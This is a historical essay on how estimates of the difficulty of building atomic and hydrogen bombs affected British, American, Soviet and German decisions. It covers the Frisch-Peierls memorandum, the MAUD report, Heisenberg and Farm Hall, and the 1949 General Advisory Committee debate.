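Frisch and Peierls gave the memorandum to a senior physicist at Birmingham, who passed it to the government's scientists. By Peierls's account, it reached a committee that had just decided nothing could be done about uranium in wartime and was about to disband. The government then set up a new group under George Thomson, known as the MAUD committee, to find out whether a bomb was possible.

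This is unusually good evidence that an estimate led scientists to act as they did. Britain had already been at war for six months, but that had not persuaded the earlier committee to continue. The main change was in how much uranium a bomb seemed to need. The Bodleian Libraries' *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, 1940, 1978-1995*, a catalogue of Peierls's papers, notes that all the histories of the period acknowledge the memorandum's part in setting up MAUD, the British bomb project that followed it, and the Manhattan Project.

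The MAUD committee took more than a year to reach its conclusion. Its July 1941 report gave more accurate figures than the memorandum, but they were still too low, as the comparisons by Ord and Reed show.

| Quantity | Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | MAUD report, July 1941 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical mass of uranium-235 | About 0.6 kg | About 9 kg | About 45 kg |
| Uranium in one bomb | 5 kg | 10 kg | Five or six times the MAUD figure |
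| Size of the explosion | Several thousand tons of dynamite | About 3,600 tons of TNT | About 13,000 tons of TNT |
| Cost of the separation plant | "Certainly not prohibitive" | $20 million | At least $870 million |
| Running cost per bomb | No figure | $1.4 million | About $97 million |

The committee underestimated the cost of the plant by a factor of more than 40 and the running cost per bomb by a factor of about 70. Its estimate of the uranium required was closer than it looks, because the American bomb contained more than it needed. Its estimate of the explosion was close enough for planning.

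The British sent the report to the United States, where Lyman Briggs, the head of the government's uranium committee, filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He told Ernest Lawrence about the results, and the two of them urged officials in Washington to act on them.

Ord calculates that the American government spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before September 1942 and more than a hundred times as much in the three years after. By then, fear of a German bomb was determining how fast the work went. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alvin M. Weinberg’s Interview*, Weinberg, who assisted Eugene Wigner in Chicago, describes how this fear made Wigner rush to get a reactor built.

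### Did underestimating the difficulty help to start the work?

Ord compares a government deciding whether to build the bomb to a bidder in an auction where everyone pays but only those who bid enough get anything. A government that spends too little loses its money and gets no weapon. Before 1945 nobody knew how much the bomb would cost, which made governments reluctant to begin. An estimate that was far too low would have made starting look much less risky than it was.

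The low cost estimate probably mattered in Britain. Peierls recalled that he and Frisch thought the weapon would be worth having even if the separation plant cost as much as a battleship, and admitted that this greatly understated the cost. A country fighting for survival could consider a $20 million plant, but it is much harder to imagine the MAUD committee recommending one at $870 million. Britain did not build a full separation plant during the war.

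The evidence that a small critical mass led scientists to build is weaker for America. Briggs had the optimistic figures and did nothing with them, so a low estimate was clearly not enough to prompt action. The government, once committed, was not put off by the high cost. The whole programme cost about as much as nine days of the country's war spending, and the government might well have paid for it even if it had known the true figure in 1941.

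Some of the gap also comes from a choice to hurry. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) attributes much of the cost to the compressed schedule, which led the Americans to pursue all the possible methods at once in case some failed. A slower programme would have cost less, so the factor of 40 overstates how badly the committee misjudged the problem.

Ord gives another example of helpful ignorance. The Americans discovered late that the plutonium from their reactors would not work in the simplest kind of bomb. He thinks that if they had foreseen this, they might have abandoned plutonium, which turned out very well for them. The British underestimate probably helped to start the American programme indirectly, by leading the British to do the work that Oliphant then took to the United States.

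### Flerov and the silent journals

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov had better evidence of a foreign project than Frisch and Peierls had. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he noticed from foreign journals that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin.

Flerov also attacked his colleagues' pessimism. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* quotes him telling Stalin that the main argument against uranium was that success would be too good to be true, since "Nature seldom proves favorable to man." He had a point, since this is a proverb and not evidence about uranium. But Soviet doubts had a technical basis too. According to Ord, Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which uranium and moderator formed a uniform mixture, and had correctly calculated that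 such a reactor would not run on natural uranium. They had missed the option of keeping the two materials separate. In 1943 spies reported that the Americans and British were using natural uranium, and the Soviet team found a workable arrangement almost at once.

So an attentive reader could infer from the censorship Szilard and Breit had worked for that the Americans took the bomb seriously. Ord doubts that the Americans could realistically have avoided this, because somebody will notice when prominent people stop publishing. In this case secrecy lowered a rival's estimate of the difficulty, since the Americans were unlikely to hide work that was making no progress.

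The effect of Flerov's letter is hard to judge. John Cairncross, a Soviet spy in London, had sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, and by early 1942 several spies had reported that America, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb. Stalin's government would probably have expanded its research without Flerov. Still, by 1943 the programme had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. Soviet leaders were fighting for the country's survival and could spare few people to build a bomb, even if they believed one was possible.

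### When the German bomb failed to appear

If scientists were building the American bomb because they feared a German one, they should have reconsidered when that fear went away. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come with the British team to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, did reconsider. In the autumn of 1944 a British colleague told him that there was no German programme to deter, and he promptly resigned. Officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why. He is generally described as the only scientist to leave the project for that reason.

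Rotblat had no special information, and he recounted in 1985 that the others at Los Alamos could have learned the same thing. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the work continued without a pause to the first test in July. Most of the scientists, then, kept working after losing the belief about Germany that had led them to start. By that time the war with Japan was still going on, they had spent years on the problem, and they were very close to solving it. Any of these could have kept them there, so their staying does not prove they had been insincere about Germany.

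Politicians also came to see the bomb's cost, which the MAUD committee had badly underestimated, as a reason to use it. Szilard reported that James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told him that the government had spent two billion dollars and Congress would want to know what it had got for the money.

Some scientists stayed and tried to limit how the government used the bomb. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use it on Japan unless the Japanese had first heard the full terms of surrender and refused them. They also asked him to consider whether using it would start an arms race. The petition went through Byrnes, who opposed it, and never reached Truman. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, dismissed many of the signers.

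Albert Einstein expressed the clearest regret. In August 1939 he signed the letter, drafted largely by Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt about uranium. He told *Newsweek* in March 1947 that he "would have done nothing" if he had known that the Germans would fail to develop a bomb. This is direct testimony that a belief about a rival's progress decided what he did, though people who regret a decision have some reason to blame it on bad information. Einstein may also have blamed himself for too much, since the letter led only to a small and badly run committee, and the large programme came after the MAUD report.

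Peierls learned the same facts about Germany and drew a different conclusion. Cathcart (1995), in *50 Years After Hiroshima*, quotes him as saying that nobody enjoys being associated with such a weapon but that what they did was "right in the circumstances". He apparently thought the work was justified because the fear had been reasonable in 1940.

### Was the race an illusion?

Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans in the 1950s and later campaigned against them, thought no one else had been racing the scientists to build the bomb. Germany decided in 1942, when the Manhattan Project had barely begun, not to attempt a programme on the American scale. On this view, the scientists' work mainly brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner. The United States would have found it much harder to justify spending on that scale in peacetime, and without the physicists' advocacy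 the bomb might have arrived years later, perhaps after Stalin's death in 1953, when the prospects for international control might have been better.

Ord accepts that the Germans never got close to a bomb but thinks that racing them was reasonable. The German government had committed itself to uranium research earlier than the American one. It also had the industrial capacity, since by his account it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. But it had too few exceptional physicists, largely because the Nazis had driven so many out. He concedes that racing had a predictable drawback, because signs of the American work slightly accelerated the German programme and so probably made a German bomb more likely. But the scientists were most afraid of Hitler having the only bomb, and an Allied bomb guarded against that.

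These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a reasonable belief can be false. It is also unclear whether delaying the bomb would have been beneficial. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* agrees that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later, but that several countries would then probably have built it at about the same time.

Ord's defence is strong for 1940 and 1941, when the Allies knew little and German victories made the worst case worth planning for. It is weaker for the later years, because the Allies could have tried harder to learn about the German programme. Ord himself finds it puzzling that they spied on it so little, given the effort they put into sabotaging its supply of heavy water. The Americans looked for evidence during the Allied invasion of Italy, but their main search began only after the Normandy landings in June 1944,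 more than four years after Frisch and Peierls had listed what to look for.

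## The German judgement that a bomb could not be ready in time

German physicists had known since 1939 that a bomb was possible in principle, but by 1942 they and the officials who funded them had concluded that it could not be ready in time to affect the war. When Allied investigators reached the German laboratories in 1945, they found nobody building a bomb, only a small research project that had never got a reactor to run. Werner Heisenberg, the most famous physicist on the project, later wrote that the conclusion had spared them from having to decide whether to build a bomb.

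### What the army learned in 1939 and 1940

The physicists raised the subject themselves, in Harteck and Groth's letter to the army of April 1939. They wrote that fission would probably make possible an explosive many orders of magnitude more powerful than any in use, and that the first country to use it would have an "unsurpassable advantage". Amand Lucas quotes the letter in Europhysics News (2007), along with Erich Bagge's recollection of a conference in Berlin a week after the war began. Bagge, a younger physicist on the project, recalled someone saying it was an open question whether one ought to do such a thing. Hans Geiger replied that if there was the slightest chance of success, "it must be done".

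In September 1939, Army Ordnance, the army's weapons office, drafted Heisenberg to find out whether fission had military uses. He answered in two reports, dated 6 December 1939 and 29 February 1940. He mentioned nuclear explosives on only two of the 41 pages, according to *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present* (Meyer and Schwarz, 2015). He wrote that uranium-235 would explode only if it was almost pure, because even a little uranium-238 would capture too many neutrons. He did not estimate how much uranium-235 a bomb would need.

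The rest was mostly a theory of reactors, and it contained nearly everything required for such an estimate. Heisenberg imagined a sphere of uranium with radius R, wrapped in a material that reflects neutrons, with a source at its centre giving off n neutrons per second. If n′ neutrons per second escape from the sphere, then

n′/n = 1 / cos(R/l)

where l, the diffusion length, depends on how easily neutrons spread through the material and how fast they multiply. As the sphere grows, more neutrons come out than the source puts in. At half a certain radius the ratio is about 1.4, at nine-tenths of it about 6.4, and at the full radius, which is πl/2, it becomes infinite. The reaction then no longer needs the source. This is the critical radius, and the same formula gives the critical radius of a bomb if l is the value for fast neutrons in pure uranium-235. Heisenberg did not work out that case.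 Frisch and Peierls did the equivalent calculation in Birmingham a few weeks after his second report.

### The army's decision and the meetings of 1942

According to Walker's *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990), German research kept pace with British and American work until the end of 1941. Army Ordnance then reviewed the project. Kurt Diebner, its own nuclear physicist, and some younger scientists probably wrote the report that strongly recommended an industrial effort to build a reactor and produce bomb material, though they admitted that a bomb itself was a rather distant prospect. Army Ordnance refused. Germany had failed to defeat Britain, the Soviet army was counter-attacking, the United States had entered the war, and other weapons needed the same scarce resources.

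Nobody reopened the decision. Walker dates it to more than half a year before June 1942, but the long report is dated February 1942, so the exact order of events is uncertain. He also rejects the usual story about the German graphite error. By his account, Army Ordnance knew of the mistake and chose heavy water because sufficiently pure graphite would have cost too much.

Heisenberg gave his best-known talks to officials at about the time of this decision or after it. The first survives in full as *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*. In it he compared neutrons to a population in which fission is a marriage and capture is a death. In natural uranium the deaths outnumber the births, so the population dies out. In pure uranium-235 hardly any neutrons die, and a large enough lump would release its energy in a fraction of a second. He called pure uranium-235 an explosive of "unimaginable force" but said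 it was very hard to obtain. He added that a working reactor would produce element 94, now called plutonium, which would be just as powerful and much easier to obtain.

That was on 26 February 1942, before senior research officials. On 4 June he spoke to military commanders and Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Meyer and Schwarz quote him as saying that a reactor might "one day" lead to an explosive millions of times more effective than existing ones. The time needed to develop a reactor depended mostly on the supply of materials, especially heavy water. Speer allowed the reactor work to continue on a small scale.

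| Date | Source of the advice | Could it work? | How much material? | How long? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1939 and February 1940 | Heisenberg's reports | Yes, with almost pure uranium-235 | No figure | No figure |
| February 1942 | The long report to Army Ordnance | Yes | 10 to 100 kg | A bomb was a distant prospect |
| 26 February 1942 | Heisenberg's lecture | Yes, with uranium-235 or element 94 | No figure | No figure |
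| 4 June 1942 | Heisenberg's talk to Speer and others | Perhaps, once a reactor existed | "About the size of a pineapple", as he later recalled | It might decide a war with America that lasted several more years |

When Field Marshal Erhard Milch asked how big a bomb would have to be to destroy a city such as London, Heisenberg reportedly answered that it would be as big as a pineapple. No document from the time records the exchange, and Bagge remembered the comparison as being to a football. A similar problem affects the claim that Heisenberg told Milch the Americans could have a reactor by the end of 1942 and a bomb two years after that. In The New York Review of Books in 1993, Peierls traced this claim to a magazine interview Heisenberg gave in 1947, and did not trust it.

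Officials therefore heard from their scientists that a bomb was possible and would be enormously powerful, but that it would come late. They turned it down because they needed weapons sooner.

### Were the physicists "spared the decision"?

Heisenberg published his account in German in November 1946, and *Nature* printed a translation in 1947. He wrote that Germany's leaders had expected an early end to the war and had forbidden any large project that did not promise quick results. He also wrote that the physicists had consciously tried to keep control of their project and had used their influence to direct it towards a reactor. He said they were "spared the decision" whether to aim at a bomb.

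These claims do not fit together well. If the physicists had steered the work away from a bomb, they had already decided against building one. Walker accepts what Heisenberg says about timing, but finds no documents to support the claim about steering and thinks it implausible. He asks why they would have tried to prevent something they knew could not happen before the war ended.

Heisenberg also changed the story in ways that helped him. He attributed the decision against industrial production to the June meeting with Speer, where he had played a large part, but Army Ordnance had already made that decision. He wrote plainly in his draft that a reactor could produce material for explosives, but in the printed article he said only that this had become more probable, and that nobody had discussed how to do it in practice. Yet in February 1942 he had told officials that reactors could produce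 such material, as a reason to be interested in them.

There is better evidence that Heisenberg was relieved. In a letter of October 1941 he called the use of atomic energy for large-scale destruction "imagination run wild", though he did not rule it out for the distant future. In August 1945 he told his colleagues, in a conversation the British secretly recorded, that "at the bottom of my heart I was really glad" to be working on a reactor and not a bomb. Peierls, a former student of Heisenberg's who worked on the Allied bomb, found this part of the explanation convincing. He added that it was anybody's guess whether the Germans would have worked on a bomb if they had thought it practical.

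But the physicists had not been spared every decision. Harteck had offered the army an explosive before the war. In July 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's close colleague, wrote to Army Ordnance about making bomb material in a reactor. Their institute filed for a patent on a bomb in 1941. So Heisenberg's phrase is true only of the last step, because nobody ever ordered him to build a bomb and he never had to obey or refuse. These earlier steps don't show that the physicists wanted Hitler to have the weapon, since promising one was also a way to get money and keep young physicists out of the army.

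Werner Heisenberg's visit to Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941 may have been an attempt at restraint. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, argues that Heisenberg wanted to know what physicists of all countries might do about the weapon in the long run. On this account, he went because he thought the bomb was still years away, which left time for an agreement. Gottstein worked at Heisenberg's institute for twenty years and heard the story from him in 1969. Bohr drafted but never sent several letters disputing the version Heisenberg gave to a journalist. Others have suspected that Heisenberg was trying to find out what Bohr knew of Allied work. Heisenberg's purpose is too uncertain for the visit to count as evidence that a belief in difficulty encouraged restraint.

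### How a hard problem makes refusal unnecessary

A physicist who expects a bomb to take many years can honestly tell his government so, and if the government expects the war to end sooner, it will not order him to build one. The result is the same as if he had refused, but he has not held anything back, and he may not know what he would have done if he had been given the order.

Only a shorter estimate of the time needed to build a bomb could have shown which German physicists objected on principle and which were merely discouraged. The estimate did not fall before Germany surrendered.

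The belief was also hard to correct, because it discouraged the work that might have corrected it. Heisenberg admitted in August 1945 that he had never worked out how much uranium-235 a bomb needed because "I never believed one could get pure '235'". The amount seemed academic while separation looked hopeless, and without a reliable figure for it, nobody had much reason to look for better ways of separating the isotope. Frisch had got around the same problem in Birmingham by asking Peierls to suppose that somebody had already done the separation.

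The Germans also applied their estimate to their enemies. They reasoned that if a bomb was too large a project for Germany in wartime, it was probably too large for America as well. An American bomb therefore seemed remote, and there was little need to race. Heisenberg told officials at both meetings in 1942 that Americans were working on uranium, but he used this to argue for continuing research and did not warn that a bomb was imminent. In Britain, by contrast, a very low estimate of what a bomb would require had made a German one seem likely.

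Heisenberg gave another reason for not pressing the government. He said the physicists would not have had the "moral courage" in the spring of 1942 to recommend employing 120,000 men on the project. He seems to have meant the nerve to stake so much on something so uncertain, since he said nothing in that remark about refusing to arm Hitler. Harteck thought they might have succeeded if the highest authorities had been willing to sacrifice everything. Germany's leaders could support a large weapons project, as they did when they put thousands of people to work on the V-1 flying bomb and the V-2 rocket. But they would not do so for a bomb that their scientists expected only in the distant future.

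The judgement was a reasonable estimate of what Germany could do. Even the Americans, who had more resources and faced no air raids, did not have a bomb ready before Germany surrendered. The German physicists were wrong about the Americans, who dropped their first bomb about three months later, while the war with Japan continued.

### Farm Hall, August 1945

After the German surrender, the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. On 6 August 1945 a British officer told Otto Hahn, the chemist who had discovered fission with Fritz Strassmann, that an atomic bomb had fallen on Japan. Hahn told the others, but Heisenberg did not believe it. He asked whether the announcement had mentioned uranium. When he heard that it had not, he said the bomb had nothing to do with atoms and suggested that "some dilettante in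 America" had bluffed the authorities.

Heisenberg said he could not imagine that the Americans had ten tons of pure uranium-235. Hahn was puzzled, because Heisenberg used to tell him that 50 kg would be enough. Heisenberg answered that he would not like to commit himself. At nine o'clock the BBC broadcast enough detail to convince them all that the bomb was real.

Later that evening Heisenberg explained to Hahn how such a bomb would work. He reckoned that splitting enough nuclei took about eighty generations of fissions, and that a neutron travelled about 6 cm between collisions. Because neutrons move off in random directions, eighty steps of 6 cm typically carry them only √80 × 6 cm, or about 54 cm, from where they began. He concluded that the lump of uranium needed a radius of 54 cm and would weigh about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy's *Bomb Apologetics* (1995) points out that a lump that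 size would weigh 13 tons, three tons more than any bomber of the war could carry.

The reasoning is also wrong in principle, because Heisenberg assumed that the lump must be large enough to hold the neutrons for all eighty generations. Many neutrons can escape without stopping the chain reaction, as long as each fission still causes more than one other on average. In a lecture to his colleagues on 14 August, he applied this condition properly, assumed a reflecting layer around the uranium, and found a critical radius of 6.2 cm. A sphere of that size has about 1/660 the volume of the earlier one and weighs roughly 19 kg.

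The scientists had meanwhile begun to discuss why they had not built a bomb themselves. Weizsäcker said he believed it was "because all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Hahn said he did not believe that, though he was thankful they had failed. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), describes how a common account took shape over the next few days. Some resisted it. Bagge told Diebner that Weizsäcker might be speaking for himself but could not speak for all of them. In the memorandum that all ten eventually signed, they wrote that Germany's technical resources had not seemed sufficient for a bomb, and did not claim to have refused on principle.

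Max von Laue, who had not worked on uranium, later called this account the *Lesart*, or "version". Critics of the *Lesart* quote him more often than any other witness. He wrote in 1959 that he had not heard anybody mention an ethical point of view. But he had given a different account in a letter to his son on 7 August 1945, which offered two explanations for the German failure: nobody had believed a bomb was possible in the near future, and none of them had wanted to put one in Hitler's hands.

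### Why historians disagree about Heisenberg

Historians had hoped that the Farm Hall transcripts, which the British government released in 1992, would settle the matter. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) explains why they did not. The British reused the recording discs, so nobody can hear the speakers' tone of voice. They transcribed only what they thought important, mainly technical talk, and almost all of it survives only in English translation. The ten men were frightened and upset, and they contradicted one another and themselves, so a reader can find a quotation to support almost any theory.

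The gap between 54 cm and 6.2 cm could mean that Heisenberg had misunderstood bombs throughout the war, or that he understood them and concealed it. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* reports a simpler explanation from Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos. Bethe thought Heisenberg had not been working on a bomb and could have found the answer earlier if he had tried.

Thomas Powers, in his 1993 book *Heisenberg's War*, argued that Heisenberg had not merely let the project die: "He killed it." According to Powers, Heisenberg kept telling everyone how difficult a bomb would be and withheld what he knew. The smaller estimates that Heisenberg gave in private lend this some support, as does a message that the physicist Fritz Houtermans sent to America in 1941, saying that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work. But Houtermans was not a member of the project. The estimate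 of 10 to 100 kg also appeared in the report to Army Ordnance, so the army had the figure even if Heisenberg was trying to hide it. And at Farm Hall on 6 August 1945 he had no German official to deceive, yet he was apparently the last man in the house to accept that the bomb was real. It is much more likely that he believed what he had been telling people.

Paul Lawrence Rose took the opposite view in 1998, arguing that Heisenberg had relied on the eighty-generation argument since 1940, had therefore believed that a bomb required tons of uranium-235, and would certainly have built one if he could. Meyer and Schwarz show that Rose misread the 1939 report. Rose took n, the neutrons from the source at the centre of the sphere, to mean neutrons produced by fission inside it, and so thought Heisenberg had misunderstood what makes a mass critical. The 1942 report also counts against Rose, because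 Army Ordnance had a figure in kilograms and still turned the project down.

However, Rose was right that Heisenberg's grasp of the problem was weak. Peierls thought Heisenberg had used the faulty argument most of the time and quoted different figures on different occasions, because he was brilliant at theory but careless with numbers. Peierls recalled that his first assignment as Heisenberg's student was to check whether the uncertainty principle, Heisenberg's own discovery, could explain a recent experimental result. A rough estimate would have shown that the effect was at least a hundred times too large for the principle to explain. The evidence on whether Heisenberg would have built a bomb conflicts. He requested money, but after the war he said he would have thought it a crime.

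Meyer and Schwarz argue that Heisenberg could easily have derived the theory of a bomb in 1940 but did not present it. They make a good case that he could have, since he only needed to put different numbers into his formula for a reactor. They also infer that he was not doing his best for the German war effort. But Peierls, who was working in Britain, also overlooked the case of pure uranium-235 until Frisch asked about it, and nobody suspects him of holding back. Heisenberg's omission is therefore poor evidence that he held back out of conscience.

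Those who believe Heisenberg knew that the critical mass was in kilograms also have to explain why he talked of tons at Farm Hall. They suggest that he suspected the British were listening and wanted to keep his knowledge as a bargaining chip. A month earlier, though, he had laughed at the idea of hidden microphones. Gottstein thinks he more likely made only a rough estimate years before and had forgotten it. Bernstein and Cassidy find it absurd that he would have hidden a deeper understanding from Hahn that night.

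Meyer and Schwarz are more persuasive about the effect of the missing calculation. Germany had no equivalent of Britain's Frisch–Peierls memorandum of March 1940, so German physicists had less reason to search hard for a way to separate uranium isotopes. By the time an estimate in kilograms reached Army Ordnance, Germany's military position was much worse. A low figure might have had more effect in 1940, although German leaders then expected to win quickly with the weapons they had.

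Walker argues that German leaders at first expected the war to end too soon for a bomb to be useful, and later could not spare the resources for one. This explanation fits the documents best and does not depend on guessing what Heisenberg secretly wanted. In his 2024 book Walker also warns against treating the scientists' confusion at Farm Hall as proof of incompetence, since they had few details of the American bomb and badly wanted to believe that they had not been outdone. Bernstein and Cassidy agree that economic considerations mattered but think the physicists also overestimated some of the technical difficulties. Reed (2025), in a review of *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, lists poor coordination among the causes of the failure, along with low priority and limited resources.

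The physicists probably did not all feel the same way about it. Diebner and the younger men who seem to have written the 1942 report asked for an industrial programme, so at least some of the scientists were ready to go on. In his diary at Farm Hall, Bagge complained that some of Germany's best physicists had done nothing to help separate uranium-235. When he and Diebner published extracts from the diary in 1957, they edited the entries to suggest that nobody had seriously thought of building a bomb.

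## Opposition to the hydrogen bomb before and after it looked buildable

The German estimate of the difficulty never fell during the war, but the American estimate for the hydrogen bomb fell in early 1951, when a workable design replaced a doubtful one. Scientists in the United States were then in the middle of a decade-long argument about the weapon.

A hydrogen bomb fuses light nuclei, using an atomic bomb to start the reaction. In the 1940s scientists called the proposed weapon the Super. They expected it to be about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and they saw no upper limit to its power, because adding more fuel would make the explosion bigger. The fuel would cost cents per gram, compared with hundreds of dollars for uranium-235 or plutonium.

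### Who backed the Super, and when

Galison and Bernstein (1989), in *In Any Light*, found that most of the leading scientists changed sides on the hydrogen bomb, some several times. Historians had previously described two fixed camps, one for the bomb and one against it. The table gives the paper's findings for five people, including James Conant, the president of Harvard and a wartime science administrator.

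| | Oppenheimer | Fermi | Conant | Lawrence | Teller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 to June 1945 | Harder than a plutonium bomb, at least three years; for it | A way to much larger explosions; for it | Worth all-out research alongside arms control; uneasily for it | A "reasonable presumption" of success; for it | Feasible soon after the atomic bomb; for it |
| August to October 1945 | "Quite favorable" prospects; against | Shared that view; against | Not on the panel that gave this advice | Shared that view; against | Possible in five years; for it |
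| 1947 | No answer within five years; reluctantly for slow research | Wanted a more pessimistic theorist than Teller on it; for it | No separate estimate; uneasily for it | Paid it little attention | For it, but did little work on it |
| October 1949 | Unsure, then better than even; for exploring it, then against | Better than even; for exploring it, then against if others also renounced it | Better than even; against | Heard it had a good chance; campaigned for it | Urgent to build it or rule it out; for it |
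| After early 1951 | "Technically sweet"; accepted it, but tried in 1952 to stop the first test | Had worked on it since 1950 | Left his advisory post in 1952, unhappy with the whole business | For it | Had a workable design; for it |

Oppenheimer changed his position four times, and only the last change looks like a response to better technical prospects.

### Turning against a bomb that looked feasible

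In June 1945 a panel of four scientists, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, told the Secretary of War that atomic bombs could probably set off fusion. They ranked research on it first among their weapons recommendations. On 17 August, eight days after the United States bombed Nagasaki, they reported "quite favorable technical prospects" for the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. In late September they advised against developing it. Compton explained that they would "prefer defeat in war to a victory" won through the human disaster the bomb would cause. He had reasoned in much the same way in 1942 about the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

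The same four men reversed their advice in about fifteen weeks while their view of the bomb's prospects stayed favourable, so a change in the difficulty estimate can't explain the reversal. During those weeks, the United States destroyed two cities and the war ended. Compton's letter suggests that the destruction mattered most, though it was also easier to decline a new weapon in peacetime. He thought the question might reopen in ten years, when there might be an international government able to make the bomb safe or unnecessary.

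Compton opposed the Super because it would probably work. Teller accepted much the same estimate but concluded that opposition was useless. He thought that the United States could have the bomb in five years and that other countries could build it too. He wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that if the bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and that refusing would only delay it by some years.

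Support returned in 1947, although nobody had become more optimistic about the design. The American plan for international control of atomic energy had failed in December 1946, and relations with the Soviet Union were getting worse. Fermi urged the Atomic Energy Commission, the new civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, to pursue the Super. Oppenheimer objected weakly and then went along. He thought scientists would need more than five years to settle whether the design would work, and that a full answer might take until 1967.

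The estimate had more influence on how much work people did. In 1944 calculations suggested that the fuel would lose heat too quickly to ignite unless it included tritium, a form of hydrogen that was extremely difficult to produce. This was one reason Los Alamos gave the Super a low priority for the rest of the war. Teller later counted only three senior physicists on the project between 1947 and 1949. One spent eight months on it, another one month, and Teller himself about two. According to Galison and Bernstein, the government's scientific advisers did not press for more because nobody knew how to build the bomb and the military had not asked for it. Work was therefore slow in those years more because people were discouraged than because they chose to hold back.

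### The advice of October 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for an effort on the Super comparable to the Manhattan Project. Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez went to Washington to lobby for it. The commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, a group of nine scientific advisers chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight of the nine met, and the committee reported on 30 October (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

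Herbert York, who later became the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, analysed the report after the government declassified most of it in 1974. The committee gave "an imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years", in a passage on feasibility that York quotes in full in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. It also warned that only a full test would show whether a design worked, and that many tests might be necessary. It could not say whether the Super would do more damage per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs.

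The committee recommended making more atomic bombs, adapting them for battlefield use, and continuing work on the booster, an atomic bomb that uses a small amount of fusion to improve its efficiency. But all eight members thought it would be wrong "at the present moment" to commit the country to an all-out effort on the Super. They disagreed about whether their opposition should be conditional.

Conant wrote the majority's statement, and Oppenheimer and four others signed it. They said the United States should never build the bomb, for these reasons:

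- Its purpose was to devastate a vast area, so using it would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians. It might become "a weapon of genocide".
- The radioactivity from a few very large bombs might have global effects.
- By holding back, the United States could set an example and put some limit on how total war could become.
- An American project would not deter a Soviet one. If the Soviets built a Super and used it, the existing stock of atomic bombs would allow a comparably effective reply.

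Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate annex, which used harsher language than the majority but proposed a more flexible policy. They called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the President to say publicly that starting to develop it would be wrong. They also proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States would very probably detect a violator's test even without inspectors, and could retaliate with atomic bombs. Galison and Bernstein take this to mean that Fermi and Rabi would have given up the bomb only if the Soviets did too.

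Both groups proposed leaving open the question of how difficult the bomb would be to build. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, had told his staff in 1945 that "only by building something do you actually finally determine feasibility". Fermi had argued in 1948 that it was unwise to remain ignorant of the possibilities. The majority now thought ignorance was safer, writing that "mankind would be far better off not to have a demonstration" that the bomb would work until world opinion changed.

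Galison and Bernstein criticise the members for never explaining how they could support slow work on the Super from 1947 and then reject the bomb. A Pentagon official similarly said at the time that he could not understand the fuss about speeding up an existing programme. One plausible answer is that slow research had committed them to very little. With three physicists working part of the time, a bomb was many years off, and they could postpone the moral question. They could no longer do so when the proposal was a crash programme with a better than even chance of success.

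### The same odds on both sides

Supporters and opponents of the bomb gave similar odds of success. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Atomic Energy Commission told President Truman that there was a better than even chance of success and that development would probably take at least three years. The commissioners split three to two against the bomb. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) gave odds of better than 50-50 and urged that the bomb get the highest priority. Estimates of difficulty therefore can't explain why Oppenheimer and Strauss took opposite sides.

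Supporters and opponents of the hydrogen bomb disagreed mainly about whether the Soviet Union would hold back if the United States did. Oppenheimer told Alvarez that the Soviets would build the bomb if the United States did, but not otherwise. Strauss told Truman that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, asked how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example.

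Some critics later suspected the committee of exaggerating the technical problems to support its moral case. York rejects this, arguing that the committee could hardly have stated the odds more positively in the circumstances. Some of the people behind the report were, if anything, less hopeful than its wording suggested. Robert Serber, a theorist who spoke to the committee, was convinced that the existing design would never work. On 21 October Oppenheimer wrote to Conant that he was not sure "the miserable thing will work", or that anyone could deliver it except by ox cart.

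In the same letter, written on the 21st, Oppenheimer said it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". Nine days later he endorsed a higher estimate of the bomb's chances of working and a complete renunciation of it. If he had opposed the bomb because he doubted it would work, his opposition should have been stronger on the 21st than on the 30th. He later said that Conant's firmness had influenced him, and in 1957 he suggested that going along with Conant had been a mistake.

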